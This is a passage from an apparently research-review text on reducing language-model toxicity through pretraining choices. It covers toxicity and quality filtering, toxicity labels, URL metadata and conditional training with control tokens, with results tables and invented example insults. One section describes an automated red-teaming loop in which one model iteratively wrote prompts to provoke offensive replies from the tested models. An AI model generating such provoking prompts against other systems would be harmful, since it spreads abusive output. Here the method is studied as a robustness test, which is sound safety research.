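To test how well each model recognised toxic text, the team fine-tuned it for 10,000 steps on labelled examples and tested it on new ones. The examples came from ToxiGen, Social Bias Frames (offensive text and the stereotypes it implies), and two rounds of DynaHate (hateful and harmless text designed to be hard for classifiers). The score is the percentage chance that the model rates a random toxic example as more toxic than a random harmless one, so guessing would score 50.

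Filtering made the models worse at identifying toxic text on both corpora. As the threshold fell from 0.95 to 0.3, the drop in average score grew from 0.7 to 0.9, 1.6, 1.8 and 5.2 percent on C4, and from 0.5 to 2.7 percent on the Pile. The large final drop on C4 came almost entirely from DynaHate, where the round 4 score fell from 84.2 to 75.6. The ToxiGen score fell only from 91.1 to 90.2. The inverse filter improved the average by 1.4 percent.

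The smaller of these differences are hard to trust, and the steady decline on both corpora is better evidence than any single row. An unfiltered C4 model also serves as the baseline for the team's quality-filter experiments, where it scores 93.1 instead of 91.2 on Social Bias Frames and 87.4 instead of 89.0 on DynaHate round 3. Chance alone can evidently move a single score by almost two points, whether this was one model tested twice or two models trained on the same text. The inverse filter's advantage on Social Bias Frames shrinks from 2.0 points to 0.1 when measured against the other baseline, but its average advantage hardly changes because the baseline differences happen to cancel out.

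The loss may depend on what a filter removes. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) examined models pretrained on data from which a subject, such as medicine, had been filtered out. They were only marginally worse than models trained on unfiltered data at identifying text on that subject, and the gap closed as the models grew. Toxicity is probably a harder case. A model trained without medical text can identify it by its unfamiliar words, but most of the words in toxic documents still appear in the filtered training data, used in other ways. The medical result therefore doesn't establish that larger models would make up the loss on DynaHate.

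### The cost in answering questions

The team also fine-tuned the models to answer questions and tested them on about 30 datasets. On C4, average performance changed by +0.2 percent at the 0.95 threshold and by −0.7, −1.2, −2.0 and −2.7 percent at the four progressively stricter ones. At the 0.3 threshold, performance fell most on questions based on web pages (−4.4 percent) and hardly at all on academic questions (−0.3 percent). The inverse filter raised the average by 1.7 percent.

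Longpre and colleagues concede that the smaller corpus may explain these declines, but later work makes that less likely. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained over 400 models on random subsets of C4, repeating the subsets to fill the training run. An 8.7-billion-parameter model trained four times on 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5 percent higher than one trained once on 178 billion tokens.

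They fitted a formula for how much repeated text is worth. If a corpus has U distinct tokens and the model repeats it R times after the first pass, the effective amount of data is

D′ = U + U × R\* × (1 − e^(−R/R\*)),

where R\* is about 15. Suppose the unfiltered corpus was just large enough for one pass, and call its size 1. The 0.3 threshold leaves U = 0.608, and filling the same training run takes R = 0.64 repetitions. The formula then gives D′ = 0.99. By this estimate, removing 39 percent of the documents at random would have cost the model less than 1 percent of its effective data.

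The 2023 study's own results also suggest that the amount of text was not decisive. A quality filter that left 73 percent of C4 improved question answering by 1.2 percent, while the toxicity filter that left 76 percent made it 2.0 percent worse. The inverse filter helped even though it removed more data than the 0.9 toxicity threshold did.

The control experiment by Trhlik and colleagues suggests that filtering hurts performance by reducing the amount of training text, but their corpus was so small that losing any of it would do more harm. At the scale of C4, the more likely cause is the kind of text that toxicity filters remove. Fiction is one possibility, since books are the most toxic part of the Pile and removing them made question answering 2.7 percent worse. Training a model on C4 with a random 39 percent removed would have settled the question, but Longpre and colleagues did not do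 this.

### Quality filters made the models more toxic

Most developers filter for quality as well as toxicity, usually with a classifier that compares web pages with writing they consider good. Longpre and colleagues used Google's classifier for PaLM, which favours text resembling Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites. It scores documents from 0 (high quality) to 1 (low quality). They tested four thresholds, removing the documents that scored above each one. For comparison, they also trained a model on C4 without its highest-quality documents.

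| Quality filter on C4 | Data kept | Toxic output | Toxicity identification | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 0.975 | 90.6% | +7.3% | −0.1% | +2.5% |
| Threshold 0.95 | 83.9% | +10.4% | +1.1% | +1.0% |
| Threshold 0.9 | 73.3% | +11.1% | +1.2% | +1.2% |
| Threshold 0.7 | 45.6% | +9.6% | +1.8% | +0.7% |
| Inverse (removes the best) | 73.3% | +9.7% | −0.9% | −3.1% |

The main text and the numbers in the full results both show that quality filtering increases the ability to identify toxicity, except for a negligible drop at the mildest threshold. According to the caption above the full results, quality filtering decreases this ability. This is probably a copying mistake, because the caption is almost identical to the one for the toxicity-filter results.

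The rise in toxic output surprised the researchers, and they only partly explain it. In these corpora, the highly toxic documents had higher quality scores than the less toxic ones, although people tend to think of toxic text as badly written. Books score well for quality but also contain a lot of profanity, insults and sex, so a filter that discards advertisements and garbled pages raises the share of toxic prose in what remains.

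Removing the best documents also made the model more toxic, by about as much, when it should have made it less toxic if that were the full explanation. The two filters may raise toxicity in different ways, with the inverse filter removing the calm, encyclopaedic writing that keeps output mild. Part of the rise may also not be real, because all five rows share a baseline that scored 3.4 percent on identity prompts here but 3.9 percent in the toxicity-filter results. Against the higher figure, the increases would be between about 3 and 6 percent instead of 7 and 11. All five would still be increases, and all five models also scored higher than either baseline on non-toxic prompts, so the direction of the effect is fairly secure, although its size is not.

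Longpre and colleagues applied each filter separately, so their results don't show what happens when a developer uses both, as many do. If the two effects add, the mildest quality filter would undo most of what the 0.9 toxicity threshold achieves. They may not add, though, because both filters may remove some of the same documents.

The benefit to question answering may also be temporary. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), models trained on an unfiltered pool of web text eventually outperformed models trained on every filtered version, including versions that kept half the pool and one that kept 2.1 percent. The experiment measured general performance, not toxicity. Its results suggest that quality filters mainly help when training is short, which would weaken the case for accepting more toxic output in return for better question answering.

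### Removing whole sources

The Pile's sources are labelled, so the researchers also grouped them into nine categories and trained nine models, each on the Pile without one category.

| Removed from the Pile | Share of data | Toxic output | Toxicity identification | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 6.9% | −6.2% | −1.3% | −2.7% |
| Pages linked on Reddit | 6.9% | −5.2% | −1.5% | −1.4% |
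| General web crawl | 26.9% | −2.1% | −1.9% | −4.8% |
| Academic papers | 12.9% | −1.2% | 0.0% | +0.2% |
| Biomedical papers | 14.9% | −0.2% | −0.2% | −1.2% |
| Chat logs, subtitles and emails | 1.2% | +0.4% | +0.1% | +0.4% |
| Code and mathematics | 19.1% | +0.6% | +0.2% | −0.1% |
| Legal texts | 9.0% | +0.8% | −0.4% | −0.6% |
| Wikipedia | 2.1% | +4.2% | −0.4% | −0.3% |

Removing books reduced toxic output more than removing any other source, even though the quality classifier ranks books near the top. It also hurt question answering more than removing any other source except the general web crawl, which is four times as large. A toxicity filter is a better way to get the same reduction. Filtering at the 0.9 threshold lowered the composite by 9.2 percent and removed 2.6 percent of the Pile.

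Removing Wikipedia, by contrast, made the model 4.2 percent more toxic. Wikipedia contains half the profanity of the average document in the Pile, but removing it raises the share of everything else by only 2 percent, which can't easily explain the rise in toxicity. Like the result of the inverse toxicity filter, this hints that neutral writing has an influence out of proportion to its volume.

Five sources, from chat logs to code, changed toxic output by at most 1.2 percent in either direction. Those changes give a rough idea of the noise in the composite, and the books and Wikipedia results both exceed it. The Wikipedia result is weaker because it comes mainly from non-toxic prompts, where the toxicity probability rose from 45.4 to 49.4 percent, and the paper elsewhere reports the same unfiltered baseline as 44.4 percent.

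### Whether fine-tuning erases the effects

Longpre and colleagues conclude that curation choices affect models in ways that "cannot be easily erased by subsequent finetuning". Some of their results support this. They measured toxicity identification and question answering after fine-tuning every model on the same task, and differences due to pretraining remained. For question answering, the fine-tuning lasted 50,000 steps.

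Their most careful evidence concerns the age of the training text, not its toxicity. They pretrained four models on web text collected up to 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022, then fine-tuned each on data from particular years. Even when the fine-tuning data came from the same period as the test text, each year between the pretraining text and the test text still lowered scores by an average of 0.4 points. That is about a seventh of the 2.8-point drop for a year's gap between the fine-tuning text and the test text.

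The team measured toxic output only in base models. They gave no model the supervised fine-tuning or preference training that developers use to make an assistant polite, so the results don't show that toxic output survives that training. Fine-tuning a model to label hate speech or find an answer in a passage is a poor substitute, because it doesn't teach the model to stop writing insults.

Longpre and colleagues note that instruction tuning and other methods applied after pretraining already reduce toxic output. They recommend that developers use pretraining to build a model's ability to recognise toxicity, rather than to prevent the model from generating it. This advice assumes that post-training works at least as well on models pretrained on more toxic text. The 2023 experiments did not test that assumption, though Li and colleagues later found that toxicity was easier to remove from models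 pretrained on more toxic data.

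## Labelling toxic text in plain words: Prabhumoye and colleagues, 2023

Filtering reduces the amount of toxic text, but it also removes whatever else those documents contained. Prabhumoye and colleagues, at NVIDIA, kept the toxic text and put a label in front of it instead. The amount of toxic text stays the same, so any change in the model's output has to come from the labels. They expected the labels to help a model recognise toxic text and so avoid writing it.

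This might work because of the training penalty. In the earlier example, an insult follows an opening 4 percent of the time. If an accurate label comes before every occurrence of the opening, the best prediction for the insult becomes 100 percent after a toxic label and 0 percent after a non-toxic one. The user can then choose the kind of text by choosing the label. If the user supplies no label, the model relies on what it learned from unlabelled text, which may be different.

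### Adding the labels

The corpus had 339 billion tokens from 15 sources, mostly web pages but also books, news, code and scientific papers. The team used part of it for each model and prepared the text in four steps:

1. Cut the documents into samples of 2,000 tokens and score each sample with Perspective API.
2. If a sample scores 0.5 or more, add a toxic label with a probability of 90 percent.
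3. If it scores below 0.1, add a non-toxic label with a probability of 50 percent (for numeric labels) or 90 percent (for sentence labels).
4. Leave all other samples as they are.

Only 4.14 percent of samples scored 0.5 or more. The team put the toxic label on nine-tenths of these, or 3.73 percent of all samples, and left the rest unlabelled so that the model would train on toxic text both with and without a label. They put the non-toxic label on 17.3 percent of samples in the numeric version and 31.1 percent in the sentence version, so most of the corpus had no label.

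The numeric version is MEDA, short for metadata, and the sentence version is INST, short for instruction. INST picks one of a few wordings at random. With two invented samples, much shorter than real ones, the formats look like this:

| Version | A sample that scores 0.03 | A sample that scores 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | The library closes at noon on Friday. | Only a brainless fool would close the library. |
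| MEDA | toxicity: 0.1 The library closes at noon on Friday. | toxicity: 0.5 Only a brainless fool would close the library. |
| INST | This is a non-toxic post. Post: The library closes at noon on Friday. | This is a toxic post. Post: Only a brainless fool would close the library. |

MEDA uses only the two values 0.1 and 0.5, whatever the exact score. When the team tried exact scores to two decimal places, toxicity probability fell by only 7 percent, compared with 36 percent for the two fixed values. The full results give about 50 percent for the fixed values, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Exact scores spread the training examples over many labels, which may leave too few examples of each.

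The team scored samples of 2,000 tokens because a score for a whole document can be misleading. One document of 9,917 characters scored 0.09, but its score averaged 0.24 when they split it into pieces of up to 5,000 characters. Even the samples may be too long. If Perspective API scores only the first 501 characters, as Hartmann and colleagues report, each label describes roughly the first twentieth of its sample.

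### Toxicity with and without the label

The team trained models with 357 million and 1.3 billion parameters, each on 96 million and on 150 million samples (about 192 and 300 billion tokens). For every combination they trained an ordinary model, a MEDA model, an INST model and a filtered one. For the filtered model, they removed the 4.14 percent of samples that scored 0.5 or more and added non-toxic ones in their place. This kept the amount of text constant. The filtering experiments of 2021 and the other 2023 study did that only by repeating the text left after filtering. The team later added three models with 8.3 billion parameters.

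They tested the models on all of the roughly 100,000 RealToxicityPrompts openings, toxic and non-toxic together. The table gives the toxicity probability.

| Parameters and samples | Ordinary | Filtered | MEDA, no label | INST, no label | MEDA, non-toxic label | INST, non-toxic label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 357M, 96M | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| 357M, 150M | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
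| 1.3B, 96M | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| 1.3B, 150M | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| 8.3B, 150M | 0.35 | 0.28 | not trained | 0.30 | not trained | 0.11 |

On average across the four smaller configurations, filtering lowered the toxicity probability by 17 percent, while MEDA lowered it by 54 percent and INST by 61 percent when the prompt included the non-toxic label. By the same rough conversion as before, the chance that a single continuation is toxic is about 1.8 percent for the ordinary model, 1.4 percent with filtering, and 0.6 percent with INST and the non-toxic label.

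Without the label, INST lowered the toxicity probability by 5 to 10 percent and MEDA by 9 to 13 percent. Both did worse than filtering in all four configurations. The 8.3-billion-parameter INST model showed the same pattern, with a fall of 13 percent without the label and 70 percent with it. Labelling therefore changed the model's response to the label much more than its default behaviour.

Because 90 percent of the toxic samples carried a label, only 0.6 percent of the unlabelled text in the INST corpus was toxic. If the labelled text had not affected the model's output without a label, that output should have been almost as mild as the filtered model's. It was more toxic than that, possibly in part because INST also labelled most of the cleanest text, so 94 percent of the unlabelled text was borderline, with scores between 0.1 and 0.5. Longpre and colleagues had found that removing very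 mild text made a model more toxic.

Two other versions of INST help test this explanation. They have the same number of toxic labels but fewer non-toxic ones. The percentages are averages over the four smaller configurations.

| Share of all samples with a non-toxic label | Fall in toxicity probability, no label | Fall with the non-toxic label |
|---|---|---|
| 3.8% | 10% | 44% |
| 17.3% | 10% | 56% |
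| 31.1% | 8% | 61% |

In the version with the fewest non-toxic labels, the unlabelled text was much like a filtered corpus. Less than half a percent of it was toxic, and a third scored below 0.1, about the same share as in the full corpus. When prompted without a label, the model trained on this version was still more toxic than the filtered one in every configuration, so the shortage of mild text can't fully explain the difference. Some of what a model learns from labelled toxic text seems to carry over to prompts without a label, so labelling the text does not limit its effect as well as removing it does.

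The team never gave the non-toxic label to the ordinary model, which might also write more politely after a sentence asking for a respectable completion. Some of the 61 percent effect could therefore come from the wording of the prompt. The wording can't explain all of it, because the same table shows the effect growing from 44 to 61 percent as the share of labelled training text increased, even though all three versions used the same kinds of prompt.

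Prabhumoye and colleagues acknowledge that putting the toxic label in the prompt would make the model write toxic text, though they did not measure how much. Anyone who can edit the prompt can leave out the non-toxic label or replace it with the toxic one, whereas a model trained on filtered data has no such labels to change.

The team used Perspective API both to choose the labels and to score the output. They ran no human evaluation for these models, relying instead on an earlier paper, co-written by three of them, that found a correlation of 0.97 between human and classifier scores. That finding is hard to reconcile with the 2021 results of Welbl and colleagues, in which the classifier agreed less with human raters as detoxification got stronger. The direction of the INST result is probably right, but its size depends heavily on the classifier.

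### Stricter filtering and later training

Filtering lowers toxicity more when the threshold is lower, because more toxic text is removed. In the smallest configuration, replacing every sample that scored 0.5 or more lowered the toxicity probability by 18.5 percent. A threshold of 0.4, which replaced 8.07 percent of the corpus, lowered it by 31 percent, and a threshold of 0.35 lowered it by 37 percent. The amount of training text stayed the same, and there was no measurable loss of ability: average accuracy on five general language tests was between 47.4 and 48.0 percent, compared with 47.5 percent for the ordinary model. For a developer who can't control the prompts, the 0.35 filter is a much better choice than INST, which lowered the toxicity probability by only 7 percent without its label in the same configuration.

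The team also tried filtering out whole documents without replacing them. This removed 2.5 percent of documents and lowered the toxicity probability by only 4.6 percent, which they took as evidence for scoring samples instead of documents. But the document filter also removed less text and left a smaller corpus, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference in results came from scoring whole documents.

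Prabhumoye and colleagues compared INST with two methods that developers apply after pretraining. SGEAT, by Boxin Wang and colleagues (2022), fine-tunes a model on non-toxic text the model itself generated. On a model of the same size and corpus, SGEAT lowered the toxicity probability by 38 percent and worsened perplexity by 9 percent, while INST lowered the toxicity probability by 60 percent and worsened perplexity by less than 1 percent. DExperts, by Alisa Liu and colleagues (2021), steers generation with two extra models. It lowered toxicity more than INST (70 percent against 64) but cut accuracy on the language tests by 15 percent. However, SGEAT and DExperts work on any prompt, while the INST figures depend on the label. Without the label, the INST model in the SGEAT comparison lowered the toxicity probability by only 5 percent.

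Labels from the start of pretraining worked far better than the late labels that Gehman and colleagues gave GPT-2 in 2020, which barely reduced toxicity on non-toxic prompts. This fits the idea that labels need to come early, but the amount of labelled text also differed greatly, and even the smaller INST runs included about 33 million labelled samples. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) found in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* that a model responded best to harm tags when they appeared from the beginning of pretraining, although starting earlier also meant more tagged text.

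### Recognising toxic text

Prabhumoye and colleagues expected filtering to weaken a model's ability to recognise abuse and labelling to preserve it. They tested this with four questions from Social Bias Frames: whether a text is offensive, whether it is an intentional insult, whether it is lewd, and whether it targets a group or an individual. Each prompt included 32 solved examples, and the models had no fine-tuning. As before, guessing would score 50.

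| Parameters and samples | Ordinary | Filtered | MEDA | INST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 357M, 96M | 50.6 | 51.2 | 50.1 | 50.2 |
| 357M, 150M | 50.0 | 52.2 | 49.5 | 51.1 |
| 1.3B, 96M | 53.0 | 55.9 | 57.2 | 53.9 |
| 1.3B, 150M | 53.8 | 53.2 | 53.5 | 54.9 |
| 8.3B, 150M | 54.7 | 61.0 | not trained | 61.7 |

The scores from the four smaller configurations can't show whether labelling helps, because the smallest models scored at chance level and the 1.3-billion-parameter models did little better. The paper nonetheless presents INST's average gain of 1.3 percent across these configurations as an improvement. Filtering had the largest average gain, at 2.5 percent, the opposite of what the team expected.

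Only the largest models do well enough for a useful comparison, and among them the filtered and INST models improved on the ordinary model by about the same amount. With one run of each, this is weak evidence that filtering is harmless. The steady decline that Longpre and colleagues found in fine-tuned models, which scored far above guessing, deserves more weight.

Labelling did not clearly reduce performance on other tasks. Accuracy on the five language tests changed by −1.3 to +1.4 percent relative to the ordinary model. Adding the non-toxic label to the prompt did not hurt performance on E2E, a test of turning structured data into sentences.

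### Labels in larger models

According to the technical report by Anil and colleagues, Google added toxicity control tokens to a fraction of the pretraining data for PaLM 2, its 2023 language model, so that users could ask for less toxic text at generation time. Korbak and colleagues (2023) marked individual sentences within documents as good or bad, and Maini and colleagues (2025) inserted tags inside harmful text.

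Recent work on labels has mostly had goals other than reducing toxicity. In *Step 3.5 Flash*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a model of the same name with 196 billion parameters. They put a line of metadata before each training document, giving its type, language, subject and source. They present this as a way to make training more efficient and do not report its effect on toxicity, but their work shows that labelling an entire corpus is practical at a far larger scale than in the 2023 experiments.

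*Introspective X Training* (Cui, Lu and colleagues, 2026), an NVIDIA project that Prabhumoye worked on, is a closer parallel. A language model rated documents for quality, and the team put the rating, from low to high, in front of the text. They trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model from scratch with labels on its mathematics and code documents. It averaged 48.7 on eight tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding, compared with 43.1 for an ordinary model. The ordinary model could use the same labels at test time, a check missing from the INST experiment, so the wording of the prompt does not explain the gain. Quality labels have the same limitation as toxicity labels. In a related experiment that added labels partway through pretraining, the advantage almost disappeared when the team left the label out of the prompt.

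A label in the prompt is just more text. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *Steerable by Design* by feeding 844 kinds of label into the model through a separate input that the prompt can't overwrite.

### A web address as the label

Labelling toxicity requires running a classifier over the whole corpus, but most web documents already come with a web address. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the site's address, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each document for the first 90 percent of training. They left the addresses out for the last 10 percent, which they call the cooldown.

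The cooldown matters because a model that has only seen labelled text does badly without a label. A model trained with an address on every document averaged 50.3 on ten general tests when the prompt had no address, compared with 55.7 for an ordinary model. Adding the cooldown raised the average to 56.7, and mixing in 10 percent unlabelled text from the start instead raised it to 56.4. Most of the samples in MEDA and INST had no label, which probably explains why they did no harm to general ability.

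The main aim was efficiency, and a 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens matched an ordinary one trained on 240 billion. Replacing each address with a random string worked equally well, so the model gained from knowing which documents belonged together, not from the meaning of the names. Later results differ on which labels have this benefit. According to *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), web addresses speed up training but quality scores and topic labels do not, although both can still steer what a model writes. *Beyond URLs* (2025) attributes the benefit to how detailed the labels are. With fine-grained labels of several kinds, training on 60 billion tokens matched ordinary training on 100 billion.

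To measure toxicity, Gao and colleagues sampled 4,096 passages of up to 128 tokens from each model, either with no prompt or with only the Wikipedia address. They scored the passages with Detoxify, a classifier trained on nearly 2 million comments that people had labelled. No toxicity classifier had labelled the training text, so the labels and the scores were independent, unlike in the INST experiment. Toxic output was several times less likely with the Wikipedia address than with no prompt.

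The address also lowered toxicity in the ordinary model, though by less. Web pages often contain addresses, so a model can learn what Wikipedia's text looks like without any labelling. This makes it more likely that some of INST's 61 percent reduction in toxicity came from the label's wording and would have appeared in an ordinary model too.

A Wikipedia address also changes the subject and style of the text that follows, and encyclopedia articles rarely contain insults. The benefit may not hold when the model has to continue a prompt. In the 2020 results, CTRL, which also learned from text labelled by source, lost most of the advantage of its Wikipedia setting in that case. Gao and colleagues did not test prompts that already point towards another kind of text, where a user would need the label most.

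They did not study post-training either. The address still lowered toxicity after the cooldown, the last tenth of training, in which the documents had no addresses. This is slight evidence that the effect may persist.

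## Training with good and bad control tokens: Korbak and colleagues, 2023

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) tested whether labels reduce toxicity more when they are introduced early. They trained some models on labelled text throughout and others on ordinary text and then labelled text. They also compared labelling with filtering and with three ways of changing the training penalty.

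The team repeated the comparison on two other tasks, writing Python code that follows the language's style guide and avoiding personal data. The results help show which of the toxicity findings apply more generally.

### One document, six training objectives

A training document x consists of n sentences, x₁ to xₙ. The model π assigns it a probability, and ordinary pretraining adjusts the model's weights to make this quantity as large as possible:

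L(x) = log π(x₁) + log π(x₂ | x₁) + … + log π(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given", so each term is the log-probability of a sentence given the sentences before it. Making L larger is the same as making the penalty per token smaller.

The five alternatives also need a score for each sentence. The reward R(xᵢ) is minus the probability that sentence i is toxic, according to the Detoxify classifier. It runs from −1 for a sentence that is certainly toxic to 0 for one that is certainly harmless. Filtering uses the average reward of the document and a threshold t:

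L(x) = log π(x₁, …, xₙ) if [R(x₁) + … + R(xₙ)] / n > t, and 0 otherwise

Conditional training keeps every document but puts a control token cᵢ in front of each sentence. This is a "good" token if R(xᵢ) is at least t and a "bad" token if it is lower:

L(x) = log π(c₁, x₁, c₂, x₂, …, cₙ, xₙ)

In this invented example, a document reads, "The bus was late. The driver is a worthless idiot. We got home at nine." Detoxify gives the three sentences toxicity probabilities of 0.0002, 0.9 and 0.0003, and the model gives them log-probabilities of −12, −20 and −15.

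- In ordinary pretraining, L = −12 − 20 − 15 = −47. The model can increase L by making any of the sentences more probable, including the insult.
- With filtering, the average reward is −0.9005 / 3, or about −0.30. The threshold for toxicity was −0.00078, so L = 0 whatever the model predicts. It learns nothing from the insult or from the two harmless sentences.
- In conditional training, the threshold was −0.00056, so the tokens are good, bad, good. Suppose the model gives these tokens probabilities of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.7, which add −1.8 in total, and the bad token makes the insult easier to predict, at −17 instead of −20. Then L = −12 − 17 − 15 − 1.8 = −45.8. The model learns from all three sentences, but it learns to expect the insult after a bad token.

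The team generated text by starting with the good token and blocking the model from producing either control token after that. Otherwise, the model could have produced a bad token and followed it with an insult. The team also left the control token off a random 1 percent of training sentences, which slightly improved the model's general ability.

Korbak (2024) explains the method with Bayes' rule in his doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences*. The probability of a text given the good token is proportional to its ordinary probability times the chance that the classifier would call it good. Suppose an opening has a polite continuation 60 percent of the time, a blunt one 36 percent and an insult 4 percent, and the classifier approves all of the polite ones, half of the blunt ones and none of the insults. The products are 0.60, 0.18 and 0, which add up to 0.78, so after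 a good token the model should be polite 77 percent of the time and blunt 23 percent. Blunt text becomes rarer even though only the insults disappear, which may be why conditional training made the models' vocabulary somewhat less varied.

The other three objectives change how much each sentence counts. Unlikelihood training treats good sentences as usual, but for each token of a bad sentence it replaces log p with log(1 − p), which grows as the token becomes less probable, so the model learns to avoid the insult. Reward-weighted regression multiplies each sentence's log-probability by e^(R/β). With β = 1, the value used for toxicity, the insult in the example gets 41 percent of its normal weight. Advantage-weighted regression works similarly, but replaces R with the difference between R and the model's own estimate of R.

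### A small model and very strict thresholds

All the models had 124 million parameters and the architecture of the smallest GPT-2. The team trained them on 3.32 billion tokens, about the ideal amount for that size according to the scaling laws they followed. The toxicity experiments used a sample of 1.95 million documents from the Pile. Filtering left fewer documents, so the team repeated them to reach the same number of tokens.

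Korbak and colleagues tried several thresholds for filtering and conditional training and kept those with the best balance of low toxicity and general ability, which were very strict. A sentence got the good token only if Detoxify scored its chance of being toxic at 0.056 percent or less, so the bad token probably marked many sentences that no reader would find abusive. On the other two tasks, a single detected piece of personal data or style violation was enough for a bad token.

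The filter was also strict. If one sentence scored 0.6 and the rest scored 0.0003, the filter would remove any document shorter than about 1,250 sentences. The average document had only about 1,700 tokens, so the filter must have removed almost every document that contained a clearly toxic sentence. Both Welbl and colleagues and Longpre and colleagues scored whole documents, so scoring by sentence is one likely reason filtering did so well here.

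The team chose the thresholds using the same two measures they later used to rank the methods. Ordinary pretraining has no threshold to tune, so the comparison slightly favours the alternatives.

### Less toxic text at little cost

The team generated 4,096 passages of 10 to 128 tokens from each model. The conditional model was prompted with only the good token, and the other model had no prompt. Average toxicity was 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 after conditional training, which is 92 percent lower.

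These figures are averages of Detoxify's probabilities, not shares of toxic passages, but they set an upper limit on those shares. With an average of 0.0141, at most 2.8 percent of passages can score 0.5 or more, because a larger share would push the average higher even if every other passage scored zero. For the conditional model, the limit is 0.22 percent.

Filtering came second to control tokens in reducing toxicity. With both methods, toxicity was still falling when training ended, so more data might have lowered it further. The two reward-weighted methods reduced toxicity only slightly. With β = 1, even a sentence that is certainly toxic keeps 37 percent of its weight, so the model still learns to imitate it.

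Detoxify both labelled the training sentences and scored the output, so the size of the drop in toxicity is less certain than its direction. The conditional model's score applies only to text generated after a good control token.

To measure general ability, the team first checked how well each model predicted text written by GPT-3, OpenAI's much larger 2020 model. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log p(x) − log π(x) over texts x that GPT-3 wrote, where p is GPT-3's probability and π is the tested model's. Of the five alternatives to ordinary pretraining, conditional training was closest to GPT-3 on the toxicity task. The team acknowledge that this measure favours models trained in the ordinary way, as GPT-3 was. On the LAMBADA benchmark, conditional training did slightly better than ordinary pretraining.

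Korbak and colleagues also fine-tuned each model on eight tasks from GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, and averaged the scores.

| Training objective | Batch size, toxicity models | GLUE, toxicity models | GLUE, personal-data models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64 | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Conditional | 64 | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Filtering | 64 | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| Unlikelihood | 64 | 68.8 | 72.9 |
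| Advantage-weighted | 1,024 | 66.0 | 72.7 |
| Reward-weighted | 1,024 | 58.2 | 70.1 |

A model with random starting weights and no pretraining scored 53.4, and OpenAI's GPT-2 of the same size scored 76.0. The differences between ordinary, conditional and filtered pretraining are small. The team repeated the fine-tuning three times, and the scores typically varied by about half a point, but these repeats don't measure how much the scores would change with a second pretraining run.

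The reward-weighted model's 58.2 is surprisingly low for a method that only reduces some sentences' weight. The reason may be batch size, which the team chose separately for each method. A batch 16 times as large means one-sixteenth as many updates from the same text. On personal data, where every method used batches of 64, both reward-weighted methods did about as well as the others. Their poor results on toxicity are therefore weak evidence against weighting by reward.

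### The trouble with unlikelihood

Unlikelihood training reduced toxicity a lot but damaged the model. Its accuracy on LAMBADA was very low. It scored 81.9 on SST-2, the GLUE task of classifying text as positive or negative, compared with 89.0 for the ordinary model and 79.9 for the model without pretraining.

The strict threshold probably made this worse. The model learned to avoid every sentence with a toxicity probability above 0.078 percent, which must have included a lot of harmless emotional language. A later experiment supports this explanation. In *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) mixed toxic Reddit posts into the last 4 billion training tokens of OLMo 1B, an open model, and applied unlikelihood only to sentences that a different classifier scored above 0.99. General prediction did not get worse, and perplexity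 on harmless Reddit text was 17.9, only slightly higher than the 17.2 of a model given only the harmless Reddit sentences. When they also penalised possibly toxic sentences, the model got slightly worse.

Wang and colleagues also tried leaving toxic tokens out of the training loss while keeping them in the text the model reads. The model learns to use those tokens to predict what follows, but is not trained to produce them. Both of their methods made the model better at recognising toxicity than ordinary training on the same posts, without making its output more toxic. After instruction tuning on 150,000 examples, the methods still offered the best balance between recognising toxicity and avoiding toxic output.

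One objection to control tokens is that the model still learns to write toxic text and can produce it when given the bad token. Korbak and colleagues didn't test this, because they always generated text after a good token.

### Prompts designed to provoke the model

The team also tested the models against adversarial prompts. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, wrote prompts likely to draw offensive replies. The team scored each new prompt by how toxic the replies were, and InstructGPT used the higher-scoring prompts as examples for the next round. The team ran ten rounds and repeated the procedure ten times for each model.

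After ten rounds, conditional training still gave much less toxic replies than ordinary pretraining. Replies to the most effective prompt against each model had an average toxicity of 0.96 for the ordinary model, 0.16 for the conditional model, and 0.008 for the unlikelihood model. Unlikelihood was also unusually robust on difficult prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, but it was the least robust method on personal data.

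None of the models was safe, since every alternative gave worse replies as the rounds went on, with no clear sign of the scores levelling off. The adversary also had limited access, because the team put the good token before every prompt to the conditional model and blocked the bad one.

### Giving the feedback late

To compare early with late feedback, Korbak and colleagues took the ordinary model after 50 percent and after 90 percent of its training data, and continued training on the rest with each of the five alternatives. The late models therefore saw as much text as the model with control tokens from the start, in the same order, but only the last 1.66 billion or 330 million tokens came with feedback.

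On all three tasks, the models that switched to control tokens late in training did worse than those trained with them from the start. The gap was larger for the models that switched 90 percent of the way through. On toxicity and personal data, adversarial prompts also drew bad output from the late models more easily. On personal data, the late model did as badly after one round of these prompts as the model trained with control tokens from the start did after ten.

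In this comparison, Korbak and colleagues give exact scores only for personal data, which they measure as detected items per character. The detector counts names, places and organisations as well as email addresses and phone numbers, so items are common even in harmless text.

| When the feedback began | Items per character | About one item every |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.0013 | 770 characters |
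| After 50% of the data | 0.0018 | 560 characters |
| After 90% of the data | 0.0023 | 430 characters |

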